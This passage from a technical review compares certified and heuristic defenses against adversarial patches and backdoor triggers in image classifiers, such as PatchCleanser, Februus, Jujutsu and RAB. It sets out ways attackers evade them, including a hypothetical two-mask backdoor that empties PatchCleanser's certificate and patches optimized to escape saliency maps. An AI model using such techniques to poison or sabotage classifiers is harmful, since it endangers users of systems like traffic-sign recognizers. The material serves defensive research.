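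The lower clean accuracy in the first two rows also fits the rule's weakness. When c = 1, a single stray label on a clean picture appears exactly once, so CertMask returns it. Lyu and colleagues instead attribute the difference in accuracy to a larger c reducing the number of masks, but in their formula the number of masks grows with c.

If the classifier is right under every single mask on the clean image, the mask that hides the patch will always produce the true label, so an attacker can never make every mask produce the same wrong label. A defender can then raise an alert whenever the labels differ. Minority Reports, which predates PatchCleanser, works this way. Xiang and colleagues' own version of it certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, close to CertMask's 75.5%.

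The two defenses used different masks, so the similarity isn't proof, but CertMask's figure looks more like a certificate of detecting an attack than of labeling the image correctly. A detection certificate is weaker because an attacker can trigger the alert every time and leave the system without an answer. That may be acceptable where a person can take over, but not in a driverless car.

If this reading is right, CertMask's 75.5% shouldn't replace PatchCleanser's 62.1% as the best certified result for recovering the label. Lyu and colleagues also list MSGreedyCutout, from a 2023 paper on training classifiers for certified patch defenses. Its 82.4% clean accuracy and 64.9% certified robust accuracy would be a smaller improvement on PatchCleanser.

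The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful, because CertMask can use many more masks than PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But for a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and c = 6, CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser uses 36, needs no second round on most clean images, and in its challenger version never makes more than 71 predictions. Lyu and colleagues report no running times and no results against an actual attack.

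## What happens when each kind of defense meets the other attack?

PatchCleanser's theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a defender could run PatchCleanser unchanged on a backdoored network. When Sun and colleagues did this as a comparison for BDMAE, about half of the attacks still succeeded, even though a trigger only a few pixels wide seems like an easy case. Two backdoor defenses did even worse when other researchers ran them on adversarial patches.

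### PatchCleanser on backdoored networks

Sun and colleagues adapted the published PatchCleanser code to the poisoned networks they had used for BDMAE. They also built a variant that takes a vote where the original requires unanimity. This table gives the results as percentages. Without a defense, the attack success rate was at least 99% on all three datasets.

| | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
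|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 89.9 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, variant | 57.6 | 86.1 | 1.9 |
| VGGFace2, original | 93.0 | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| VGGFace2, variant | 50.7 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, original | 78.9 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, variant | 52.1 | 78.0 | 0.1 |

The original was 9 points more accurate than BDMAE on clean pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. On attacked pictures, however, it returned the target label about half the time. Even a single colored pixel succeeded on 60.7% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the 65.0% for a white 3 × 3 square.

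Results were worse on traffic signs. When the trigger was a white 3 × 3 square, the original lowered the attack success rate only from 98.5% to 94.6%. The variant lowered it to 5.5%, but labeled just 11.3% of clean signs correctly.

### One stray label is enough

A mask can easily hide triggers this small, so the problem probably lies in the theorem's other condition, that the classifier must be right under every pair of masks. Sun and colleagues' diagnosis supports this. Even when the first mask hides the trigger, a second mask may produce a label that is neither the true one nor the target. PatchCleanser then falls back to its default and returns the target label, as it returned "cat" because of the label "fox" in the 12-pixel example.

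The results fit this account. On CIFAR-10, recovered accuracy and attack success add up to 98.9%, so nearly every picture that PatchCleanser failed to repair received the target label.

Even rare stray labels can do this much damage. Suppose that one of 36 masks hides the trigger, and that adding any one of the other 35 to it has a 2% chance of producing a stray label. If these chances were independent, all 35 labels would be correct only 0.98³⁵ ≈ 49% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but a network that is 98% accurate on doubly masked pictures could still fail the check on about half of the pictures.

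The variant returns a majority vote over all predictions when the check is inconsistent. Sun and colleagues don't say exactly how they count the two rounds, but a vote dominated by the second round would explain the results. When the first mask hides the trigger, most second masks give the true label, so one wrong label doesn't change the result. On a clean picture of a dog, a first mask over the head might produce "fox", and most second masks would leave that label unchanged. The vote would then return "fox", whereas the original would have rejected it if a single second mask had produced a different label.

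Under such a vote, the proof would also no longer hold. In the 12-pixel cat picture, three of the four second masks gave the attacker's label, "dog", so a majority vote over the second round would return "dog".

### Had the networks seen masked pictures?

Xiang and colleagues got their best results from networks trained on partly masked images. Sun and colleagues don't mention masked images in describing how they trained the poisoned networks, so those networks probably weren't trained on them.

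A comparison with the certified accuracies of Xiang and colleagues suggests that this mattered. On CIFAR-10, the recovered accuracy of 43.9% is much closer to the 39.4% they certified with an ordinarily trained ResNet than to the 78.8% they certified after masked training. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the recovered accuracy of 43.4% is also closer to their 41.6% for ordinary training than to their 53.0% for masked training. On traffic signs, recovered accuracy was only 10.0%. The digits on the signs make them similar to the house numbers in SVHN, where the certified accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet was 0.9%.

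These comparisons are rough because the networks and patch sizes differ, and Sun and colleagues don't report their mask sizes. Still, PatchCleanser's poor results seem to be due more to ordinary training than to anything specific to backdoors.

Sun and colleagues assume a defender who can only query a finished model and has no training data. This defender can't retrain the network, so the 55% attack success rate is a realistic warning. But the test doesn't fairly measure what PatchCleanser could do with a suitable network, because Sun and colleagues used only convolutional networks. Xiang and colleagues' vision transformer certified 59.4% of ImageNet images even without masked training.

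Masked training is also harder to arrange when the training itself is suspect. A malicious trainer can skip it. An honest trainer with poisoned data can add masks, but some of them will hide the Post-it in a poisoned picture and leave an ordinary stop sign labeled "speed limit". That might weaken the backdoor, lower clean accuracy, or both. The experiments don't test this.

Sun and colleagues also don't report how many clean images met two-mask correctness on their backdoored networks. Readers could use that number to distinguish failures of the classifier from failures of the masks. If an image meets two-mask correctness and the trigger fits under a mask, the attack can't succeed.

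### Triggers that don't fit under one mask

Two of Sun and colleagues' harder attacks break the theorem's condition on the masks. In the first, every image has its own colored curve, often split into several fragments. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 98.4% of the time without a defense, 73.8% with the original PatchCleanser, 26.3% with the variant, and 13.0% with BDMAE.

The second attack put a checkerboard in each corner of a traffic sign. The attack success rate was 94.7% without a defense, 99.9% with the original defense and 94.0% with the variant. Two small masks can hide at most two of the corners, and the checkerboards in the other two were evidently enough to activate the backdoor.

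A single mask can cover a faint patch of noise in one corner. On ten ImageNet classes, the original defense lowered the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 38.2%, and the variant lowered it to 15.5%, about as far as BDMAE did.

### A certificate near zero

Tao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on natural backdoors, which are weaknesses they had found in normally trained models, and reported certified robustness close to 0%. The four kinds of trigger they tried were a fixed patch, a patch whose pattern and position depend on the image, and two from separate classes in their scheme. One of those classes covers changes of style, such as photo filters.

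They attribute the result to mask size. A natural trigger may cover a large area, so PatchCleanser would need masks so large that the classifier couldn't reliably label even clean pictures. This explanation makes sense when the trigger is a filter that changes the whole picture, because a mask that hid it would leave nothing to classify.

Size doesn't explain the result for patches. The natural trigger that Tao and colleagues show for VGG16 covers 0.9% of the image, and Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches more than twice that area. The planted trigger in Tao and colleagues' comparison is larger, but it is still only about 48 pixels wide, and Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of images against a 64-pixel patch. Changing the patch's content can't explain the difference either, because the certificate covers all possible content.

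One possible reason is that Tao and colleagues ran the check on pictures that already carried the trigger, when it should be run on clean pictures. They write that they applied PatchCleanser "to certify natural backdoor samples", which suggests this mistake, but they don't give the mask sizes or describe the procedure in enough detail to settle the question. Most pairs of masks leave a small trigger visible, so a successful attack would fail the check almost by definition. Their result is sound evidence that PatchCleanser can't certify whole-image triggers, but weak evidence about small natural patches.

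### Would LGS or Jedi remove a trigger?

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on adversarial patches, not backdoor triggers, and Jedi's own tests also used adversarial patches. The calculations below use each filter's formula to infer roughly how it would treat a simple trigger; they are not experimental results.

A white 3 × 3 square has strong gradients at about 12 pixels along its border. Even at full strength, they raise the average gradient of a 225-pixel block by only about 0.05, half of LGS's threshold. LGS would therefore leave the square unchanged unless the surrounding image also had strong gradients.

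A much larger white square could push a block over the threshold at the square's corners, where two edges meet. But LGS darkens each pixel in proportion to its own gradient, which is zero inside the square. The square would stay white except for part of its outline, and a backdoor might well still respond to it. The same applies to the yellow Post-it.

The effect of LGS on a checkerboard depends on the checkerboard's size. If each cell is one pixel wide, the gradient is strong at every pixel. But a 3 × 3 checkerboard and its border affect only about 15 pixels, so the average is 0.07. An 8 × 8 checkerboard affects at least 64 pixels, which raises the average to 0.28 or more. LGS would then turn most of the white cells black, much as it does with adversarial noise. A defender could choose smaller blocks to catch smaller triggers, though clean pictures might then lose more detail.

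Jedi is even less suitable because it looks for high entropy, and plain squares and two-color checkerboards have very little. Such a trigger can make the area around it look safer by lowering its entropy. For example, pasting a white 3 × 3 square into an 8 × 8 window with 64 different values lowers the window's entropy from 6 bits to about 5.6. On a completely uniform background, the square would raise the entropy, but only from 0 to about 0.6 bits.

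The later steps can't make up for this. In Byrd Victorica and colleagues' step-by-step listing of Jedi, the program sets every part of the entropy map below the threshold to zero before the autoencoder receives it, so the autoencoder would have no fragment of a plain trigger to extend. But Jedi might find a trigger made of strong random noise as easily as an adversarial patch.

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many existing triggers leave strong high-frequency traces in images, across several datasets and resolutions. High frequencies correspond to abrupt changes in brightness from pixel to pixel. Their detector caught 98.50% of triggers without information about the attack or the target model.

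This is consistent with the calculations for LGS, because a sharp border can be unusual enough for a trained detector to recognize but too short to raise LGS's block average above 0.1. Detecting that an image contains a trigger is also easier than restoring its true label. Backdoors can work without these traces, and Zeng and colleagues also showed how to make smooth triggers that lack them. They report that a detector tuned on strong smooth triggers could also recognize weaker, unseen ones.

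Sun and colleagues' blurring tests indicate more directly how much a backdoor depends on sharp detail. Their stronger blur cut the success rate of a one-pixel colored trigger on traffic signs from 100% to 0.2%. On faces, where the triggers were 15 × 15 pixel icons, the same blur left the average success rate at 89.4%. Removing fine detail can therefore disable a tiny trigger, but the shapes of larger triggers may remain recognizable.

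### Two backdoor defenses on adversarial patches

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) ran the test in the other direction. It compared its own adversarial-patch defense, also called Jujutsu, with two backdoor defenses, STRIP and Februus.

STRIP blends the suspect image with many others and records the label the classifier gives each blend. A planted trigger tends to force the same label every time, while an ordinary image produces a mixture. STRIP therefore flags the image when the entropy of the labels, not of the pixels, is low.

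On ImageNet pictures with adversarial patches, STRIP detected about 6% of attacks, while Jujutsu detected over 99%. Both had false alarm rates below 2%. Chen and colleagues explain that the patches stopped working when STRIP blended them with another picture, so the predicted labels varied as they do for clean images.

Tao and colleagues had found much the same thing with natural backdoors, which this report counts as vulnerabilities to adversarial patches. They tested STRIP on 20 normally trained ImageNet models with a patch that worked on nearly any image. On 17 of the models, STRIP missed at least 20% of attacks. They think this happens because a natural trigger exploits features the model learned from ordinary pictures, and these get mixed up with the features of the second picture. A planted trigger seems to survive the mixing better because the attacker trained the model to respond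 to it above everything else.

Februus, which repaints the brightest areas of a Grad-CAM map, did no better. Its recovered accuracy was 0.2% on VGGFace2 faces with adversarial patches. Chen and colleagues had first reproduced its published backdoor results with their copy of the program, so a faulty installation is unlikely. Jujutsu recovered 37.3% of the same attacked faces, even though its inpainting network had trained for only a week on a small part of the dataset.

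Chen and colleagues blame Februus's fixed threshold, because a patch whose influence falls below it stays in the picture. Grad-CAM maps always peak at 1 after rescaling, so some area must have exceeded the threshold, but it evidently didn't include enough of the patch. Chen and colleagues don't report results for other thresholds, and Sun and colleagues found that changing the threshold could determine whether Februus worked, even on triggers. The 0.2% result shows that a setting chosen for triggers can fail completely on patches, but other settings might do better.

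### How Jujutsu finds a patch

Jujutsu also uses a saliency map and inpainting, so its success suggests that the general approach of Februus can work on adversarial patches. It locates the patch differently, using SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM. Write S(x) for the derivative of the predicted label's score with respect to each pixel of x. This map tends to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages it over n copies of the image with different random noise εᵢ added:

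Ŝ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(x + εᵢ)

Jujutsu then averages the map over a window 51 pixels wide. A patch has many influential pixels close together, so it stays bright, while isolated bright spots on the real object fade. Jujutsu draws a box around the brightest remaining point, covering about a fifth of the image.

The box might still contain the main object of a clean picture, so Jujutsu copies the box's contents into two other pictures, in the places that least affect the classifier's output. If the classifier gives both pictures the suspect image's label, Jujutsu treats the contents as a patch and repaints the box with a generative adversarial network. If the repainted image keeps its old label, Jujutsu treats the detection as a false alarm.

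Chen and colleagues used universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Jujutsu detected 96.9% of attacks and gave the true label for 77.5% of attacked pictures, with false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones. LGS gave the true label for 53.9%. They count a picture as attacked only if the network labels it correctly without the patch, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' recovered accuracy.

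Inpainting helped most with faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 64.6% of attacked pictures got their true label when Jujutsu inpainted the box, compared with 48.1% when it only blanked the box. On ImageNet, the difference was about 2 percentage points.

The copying step protects clean pictures, but it relies on the attack having one target label. Chen and colleagues removed it from Jujutsu to handle attacks that accept any wrong label. Without that step, Jujutsu repainted the most salient area of every picture, and the false alarm rate rose to 44%. BDMAE lost accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures for a similar reason.

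A planted trigger also forces its target label on other pictures, so the copying step should expose it too. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Sun and colleagues didn't test BDMAE on adversarial patches either. They ran it on clean models, but only with images containing triggers that those models already labeled correctly.

### Patches built to escape the saliency map

An attacker who trains the model can make a trigger change the label and the saliency map independently, as Noppel and colleagues showed. A patch attacker has to work with the model as it is. Chen and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could still hide a patch from Jujutsu by choosing its pixels to maximize

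log P(t | x′) − β‖Ŝ(x′)‖²

where P(t | x′) is the probability that the network assigns to the target label. The second term counts only the part of the saliency map under the patch, and β sets the importance of keeping it dark. As in the attack by Noppel and colleagues, the optimizer needed a smooth substitute for the network's activation function.

Jujutsu reduced the average attack success rate across four datasets from 99% to 4.9%. Chen and colleagues argue that a patch attacker's two aims conflict, because the patch must influence the output enough to change the label but little enough to stay dark on the saliency map. This makes the problem harder for a patch attacker than for a backdoor attacker.

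The experiment doesn't establish how hard it is to make a patch that escapes saliency maps. Each step of the search took so much computation that Chen and colleagues used only 200 training images per patch and averaged 5 noisy maps instead of 50, and one patch still took around 18 days. They also pushed saliency toward zero across the whole patch, though a patch only has to be less salient than something else in the picture. A search for that weaker condition might succeed more often. The results apply only to SmoothGrad, so they don't show whether a patch could escape the Grad-CAM maps that Februus uses.

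A second attack, which did not target the saliency map, was more effective. Chen and colleagues optimized patches with half of their pixels removed at random, so that they would still work after a partial repair. On ImageNet, the patch fooled the undefended network only 76.8% of the time, but 23.5% of attacked pictures escaped detection. A weaker patch often fails to produce its target label on both of the other pictures, so Jujutsu wrongly classifies it as a harmless object. Even when Jujutsu repainted the entire box, these patches succeeded 22% of the time on average across the four datasets.

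## Why is there a proof for trying every mask but none for choosing one?

About half of the attacks in Sun and colleagues' tests got past PatchCleanser, even though it has a proof. This result doesn't by itself show that certificates work against adversarial patches but not against backdoor triggers.

Some certificates deal specifically with backdoors. For example, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a joint guarantee against tampered training data and tampered test images. PatchCleanser's theorem also applies unchanged to a backdoored network. Februus, LGS and Jedi have no proof because they decide what to cover by examining the attacked image. This weakness is the same for patches and triggers.

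### The theorem applied to a backdoored network

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser for attacks at test time and don't discuss networks that an attacker has trained. Tao and colleagues list it among the defenses that certify predictions in the presence of backdoors, but they don't explain why its theorem would apply. Neither paper states the argument below, which is a deduction from the theorem.

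A patch attacker chooses only the content q of the region, while a backdoor attacker chooses q and the classifier F together. The theorem covers every combination of F and q. So if a backdoored network has two-mask correctness on a clean image, no trigger within the patch region set can change PatchCleanser's prediction on that image.

Suppose a network labels any picture containing a yellow Post-it "speed limit." A defender tests it on a clean photograph of a stop sign, and it labels the photograph "stop" under all 666 combinations of masks. If an attacker then adds a Post-it to the photograph, at least one mask hides it, and the masked picture is one the network already labeled "stop." The backdoor is still in the network, but the masked picture contains nothing to activate it. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, or even that the network has a backdoor.

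The deduction requires the network to give the same answer to the same picture during the check and in use. A downloaded network with fixed weights normally does, but a malicious online service could recognize the 36 masked copies as versions of one photograph, find the Post-it in some of them, and answer "speed limit" for them all. A check on clean photographs wouldn't reveal this.

### How a malicious trainer can empty the certificate

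A trigger that fits under a mask can succeed only on images that fail the two-mask check. A malicious trainer therefore wants as many images as possible to fail it, while keeping the network accurate on ordinary images.

A malicious trainer may be able to reduce the share of images that PatchCleanser can certify just by leaving masked images out of training. Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet without masked images on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With this network, PatchCleanser had 85.1% clean accuracy but certified only 18.8% of the images. Training with masked images raised the certified share to 53.6%.

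The trainer could also deliberately choose the masks that harm the network most. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find them. For each training picture, the method tries every mask and keeps the one that produces the highest loss. It then adds each possible second mask and again keeps the worst. With 36 masks, this takes 71 predictions instead of the 666 needed to test every combination.

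Saha and colleagues trained the network to give the right label under these masks. This raised a vision transformer's certified robust accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% for a square patch covering 3% of the image. A malicious trainer could run the same search and train the network to give wrong labels instead.

In a more deliberate attack, the trainer would make the network react to the masks themselves. A published formula gives their size and position, and a black square can serve as a trigger as easily as a yellow one. If each mask on its own caused a wrong answer, PatchCleanser would fail on clean pictures too, and the defender would notice. But the trainer could make the network react only when two separate masks are present.

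Suppose a sign classifier outputs "speed limit" for a picture with a Post-it, but "yield" whenever the picture contains two separate masks. On a clean stop sign, all 36 singly masked copies get the label "stop", so PatchCleanser returns "stop" and its clean accuracy doesn't drop.

When a stop sign has a Post-it on it, the classifier outputs "stop" only under the few masks that hide the Post-it, and "speed limit" under the rest. PatchCleanser tests each mask that gives the minority label by adding a second mask. Under most second masks the classifier outputs "yield", so PatchCleanser rejects "stop" and falls back on "speed limit", and the attack succeeds every time.

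This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network can have two-mask correctness only on images of real yield signs. A defender who ran the check would find no certified images of any other sign. However, the defender couldn't tell from that result whether anyone had sabotaged the network, because Xiang and colleagues also certified almost no house numbers with a ResNet they had trained honestly but without masks.

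The two-mask attack is theoretical, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on other certified defenses. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) showed that changing the training objective or poisoning the data can plant a backdoor that makes a certifier abstain when the trigger appears. PatchCleanser always outputs a label, so a comparable attack would make it output a wrong one.

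*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) studied certificates against faint changes to the whole image. It imperceptibly altered the training images of one class, which reduced the average size of the changes that the certificates covered for that class. The attack worked even on training methods intended to strengthen such certificates. An attacker might therefore be able to weaken PatchCleanser's certificates by altering only the training data, although the experiment didn't involve patches.

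### Why the test pictures matter

A defender can discover these tactics only by running the two-mask check on correctly labeled pictures that don't already contain the trigger and that the attacker didn't choose. The labels must be correct because the check compares each prediction with the true label. The choice of pictures matters because some classes are easier to certify than others. PatchCleanser certifies hamsters far more often than screens, for example, so a test set full of hamsters would make almost any network look safe.

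The defender should also keep the pictures private. A trainer who knows which ones will be used could train the network to handle masks on those pictures and fail on others. Results on public collections such as ImageNet are therefore poor evidence about a network from an untrusted source, although they work well for comparing honestly trained networks.

An average can also hide a weakness in one class. If stop signs make up 2% of the test pictures, a network that fails the check on every stop sign loses at most 2 points of certified robust accuracy. Reporting the result for each class would reveal this, but results also vary widely between classes in networks that nobody has tampered with. A low figure would be a good reason not to rely on the network for stop signs, but it wouldn't prove tampering.

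Even a trustworthy test set only gives an estimate of the average result on similar images, and that estimate has sampling error. If a defender certifies half of 500 test images, the true rate could easily be 4 percentage points higher or lower.

A car's camera has no true label to check against. If all 36 masked copies of a new picture get the same label, the user knows that no permitted patch or trigger caused that label, because at least one mask would have covered it. But the network may still be wrong about the sign. Testing all pairs of masks on the new picture wouldn't rule this out either, because the network could give the same wrong label every time.

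Randomized smoothing classifies many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers, so it relies on the network labeling most of those copies correctly. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can make the network mislabel all the copies of one chosen input without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to PatchCleanser, with masked copies in place of slightly altered ones. A trainer who wants a face recognizer to fail on one person could make it mislabel masked pictures of that person. The certified robust accuracy over thousands of other faces would hardly change. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't cover that person's pictures.

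### Which triggers the theorem covers

The theorem restricts the trigger's location but not its appearance, which makes it useful against some triggers that are difficult for other defenses. Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers that vary from image to image as among the hardest to defend against, because many detectors rely on the attacker reusing a few triggers. PatchCleanser doesn't rely on such reuse.

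The table applies the theorem to several kinds of trigger. "Covered" means that the trigger can't succeed on images that pass the two-mask check.

| Trigger | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker within the assumed size | Yes | At least one mask hides it |
| Small patch blended faintly into the image | Yes | The theorem allows any content in the region, including a blend |
| Small patch that changes its pattern and position between images | Yes | The theorem allows every content and position |
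| Patch larger than assumed | No, unless the defender enlarges the masks | Part of it can stay visible |
| Several scattered pieces | No, unless each mask covers several areas | One piece can stay visible |
| Pattern, distortion or photo filter over the whole image | No | Hiding it would blank the picture |
| Object that was already in the scene | No | The trigger is part of the "clean" image |

Tao and colleagues describe planted backdoors that alter the whole image, such as by blending in a random pattern, simulating a reflection in glass, warping the image slightly, or applying an Instagram filter. For a blended pattern that contributes 20% of each pixel, r is 0.8 everywhere. A covering mask must have M ≤ r at every pixel, and its values can only be 0 or 1, so M must be 0 everywhere, which leaves no picture to classify.

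An object in the scene causes a different problem. Tao and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a picture "cat" when it shows both a car and an airplane. If an attacker pastes a small airplane into a picture of a car, a mask can hide it and the theorem may apply. But in a photograph taken at an airport, the airplane belongs to the clean image x, and the network may mislabel the photograph even though nobody has altered it. If the test set contains no such scenes, the certified robust accuracy won't reveal these errors.

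### What one chosen mask would have to guarantee

Februus uses a saliency map to decide which part of the picture to cover. Write A(x′) for the mask it chooses for an attacked image x′. A proof like PatchCleanser's would have to establish two facts for every permitted region r and every content q:

A(x′)(i, j) ≤ r(i, j) at every pixel (i, j)

F(x ⊙ A(x′)) = y

The first line means the mask hides the whole trigger, and the second means the network correctly labels what remains. For PatchCleanser, the arrangement of the masks guarantees that at least one hides the trigger, and the 666 predictions show whether the network still labels the image correctly when it is masked. For Februus, A(x′) can change whenever the attacker changes q, so neither line is guaranteed to hold.

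A backdoor attacker has even more control, because Februus computes its saliency map from the network that the attacker trained. Noppel and colleagues found that Februus reduced the success rate of ordinary backdoors from 100% to 7%. They then trained networks to produce the saliency map of an untampered network even when the trigger was present, and Februus repaired the wrong area, leaving the trigger in the picture. *HaS-Nets* (2020) also reports that a backdoor designed to get past defenses of this kind evaded Februus on small pictures of clothing.

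The second line can fail even when Februus finds the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the areas a saliency map highlights may contain harmless parts of the picture as well as the trigger. Masking both could remove evidence the network needs.

A defender can't practically check that the network is right under every mask Februus might choose, because a typical 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map has 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible sets of highlighted cells. Even if the network passed every check, the defender would still have to prove that the chosen mask hides the trigger.

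A proof is still possible if the defense repaints the covered area. PatchCleanser could fill each mask with inpainting instead of black, as long as the inpainting program used only the visible pixels and always produced the same result from them. Once a mask has hidden the trigger, the attacked and clean pictures give the program the same input, so the repainted pictures are identical too. The defender would have to run the two-mask check with the inpainting in place. This is another deduction from the proof.

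### Pixel filters have the same problem

LGS and Jedi select which areas to change without using the classifier, so a malicious trainer can't manipulate the selection through the classifier's weights. But the selection still depends on pixels that the attacker controls. Chiang and colleagues developed the first certified defense against patches because simple white-box attacks had broken most of the filters they tested.

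The lack of a proof has little to do with whether a defense targets patches or backdoors. LGS and Jedi were built for patches and Februus for backdoors, but all three select an area using information the attacker can influence. TRIM comes closer to an exhaustive search because it repaints many regions one at a time, but it draws those regions on the attacked image and ignores the largest ones, so it can't guarantee that any of them covers the trigger.

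Other defenses also rely on exhaustive testing for their proofs, although some prove only that they will detect an attack. *PatchGuard++* (2021) hides each group of features that a patch could corrupt and raises an alarm if the predictions disagree. *PatchCensor* (2021) certifies vision transformers by exhaustive testing.

There is no known certificate for saliency-based removal of a patch or trigger, although one may exist. The nearest methods certify something else. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify which pixels a saliency map marks as important. Their method works with any way of computing the map, and they tested 12 on five ImageNet networks. But their guarantee covers only changes with a small ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and a visible patch can change its pixels by a large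 amount. An attacker could also train the network to produce a map that is stable but wrong.

Xiang and colleagues mention ScaleCert, which uses especially important neurons to provide certified detection of patches. A measure of importance can therefore be part of a proof, but ScaleCert only detects the attack and doesn't restore the true label.

### A selective defense that does have a proof

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) shows that a defense can choose what to mask and still have a proof. The defense looks for suspicious features inside the network and removes them. To make this safe, it restricts the network so that a patch can reach only a few features.

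In an ordinary ResNet-50, each feature in the last layer can depend on an area 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of an ImageNet picture. A small patch can therefore affect features far from it. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues checked which label each feature would give by itself. A patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of features giving a wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole was then wrong 99.9% of the time. The patch also produced extremely large values, which dominated the average the network uses to reach its final answer.

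PatchGuard uses networks in which each feature depends on a much smaller area of the image, such as 17 × 17 pixels. If neighboring areas are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 6 × 6 features out of 26 × 26, or about 5% of them. An attacker who controls so few features needs unusually large values to change the final answer, and PatchGuard detects and removes such values. Smaller values may escape detection, but they can't change the answer on certified images.

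A defense that chooses one mask can therefore also have a proof, if it has a reliable limit on what the attacker can do and checks the worst case within that limit. Februus has no such limit, because it runs on ordinary networks in which a patch or trigger can affect the entire saliency map.

PatchGuard's limit should also hold if the trainer is malicious, because the size of the image area that affects each feature depends on the network's layout, which a defender can inspect, and not on its weights. But as with PatchCleanser, the trainer could make the network fail the check on most images.

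Goldwasser and colleagues use randomness so that an attacker can't predict what the defense will do. They explain the idea with an addition program that an attacker has corrupted to give wrong answers to some sums. To add 3 and 4, keeping only the last digit, the user picks a random number, say 8, and uses the program to compute 3 + 8, which gives 1, and 4 − 8, which gives 6. The user then uses it to compute 1 + 6, which gives 7. The attacker may have corrupted 3 + 4, but can't predict which sums the program will receive. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

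Goldwasser and colleagues use this approach to remove backdoors from some machine learning models without finding them first. Their proofs assume nothing about the model, but they require the true labels to nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. There's no known way to write the recognition of a stop sign as a sum of simpler parts. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real-world models.

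## What do existing certificates against backdoors guarantee?

PatchCleanser's theorem protects a backdoored network only on images that pass the two-mask check, and a malicious trainer can make most images fail it. Most certificates designed for backdoors assume instead that an honest defender trains the model on images that an attacker may have altered, and they limit how much those alterations can change the model's answers.

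Some of these certificates cover only triggers too faint for most people to notice, and others cover only a few dozen poisoned images among tens of thousands. None of them protects a user who downloads a network that someone else trained.

### Hiding a small change in noise

Several of these certificates extend randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for attacks at test time. The defender adds separate random noise to each of many copies of a picture, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise is usually Gaussian, so each pixel value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

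Suppose an attacker changes the picture x by δ. The noisy copies of x form one cloud, and those of x + δ form another. If δ is small compared with the noise level σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and many noisy pictures could have come from either one. The classifier gives such a picture the same label whichever cloud it came from. A label that dominates the first cloud must therefore still appear in the second.

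If a label has a share p of the first cloud, its share of the second is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ₂ norm of the change, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "stop" and the attacker makes a change of norm σ, at least 61% still get that label. If the change has norm 1.28σ, the share could fall to 50%, and the label is no longer guaranteed.

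Write p_A for a lower bound on the share of the most common label, and p_B for an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. The winning label can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Like PatchCleanser's proof, the proof for smoothing doesn't depend on how the classifier works, but it assumes a limit on the size of the change instead of its location. Smoothing can therefore guarantee robustness to a faint pattern over the whole image, but the norm of a bright sticker is usually too large for the guarantee to apply.

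### RAB puts the noise in the training data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to a whole training set. It treats the pixel values in all the training pictures as one long list of numbers, so a poisoner who adds a trigger to several pictures makes one change to that list. RAB copies the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every picture, and trains a network on the result. It repeats this to train up to 1,000 networks, which then vote on each test picture.

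If the attacker changes training picture i by δᵢ, the vote is safe when

√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

When the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r pictures, the left side becomes √r · ‖δ‖. So poisoning four times as many pictures halves the largest trigger norm that RAB can certify.

Suppose σ is 0.2, and 900 of 1,000 networks vote "stop" while 100 vote "speed limit". If those shares are used directly, the right side is 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.256. A trigger of norm 0.1 is then harmless in up to six training pictures, because √6 × 0.1 = 0.245, but a seventh would exceed the limit. In practice, RAB first adjusts both shares for sampling error, which lowers the limit somewhat and leaves a small chance, set at 0.1% in the experiments, that the certificate is wrong.

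The defender computes all this from the networks they trained on possibly poisoned data, so they don't need a clean copy.

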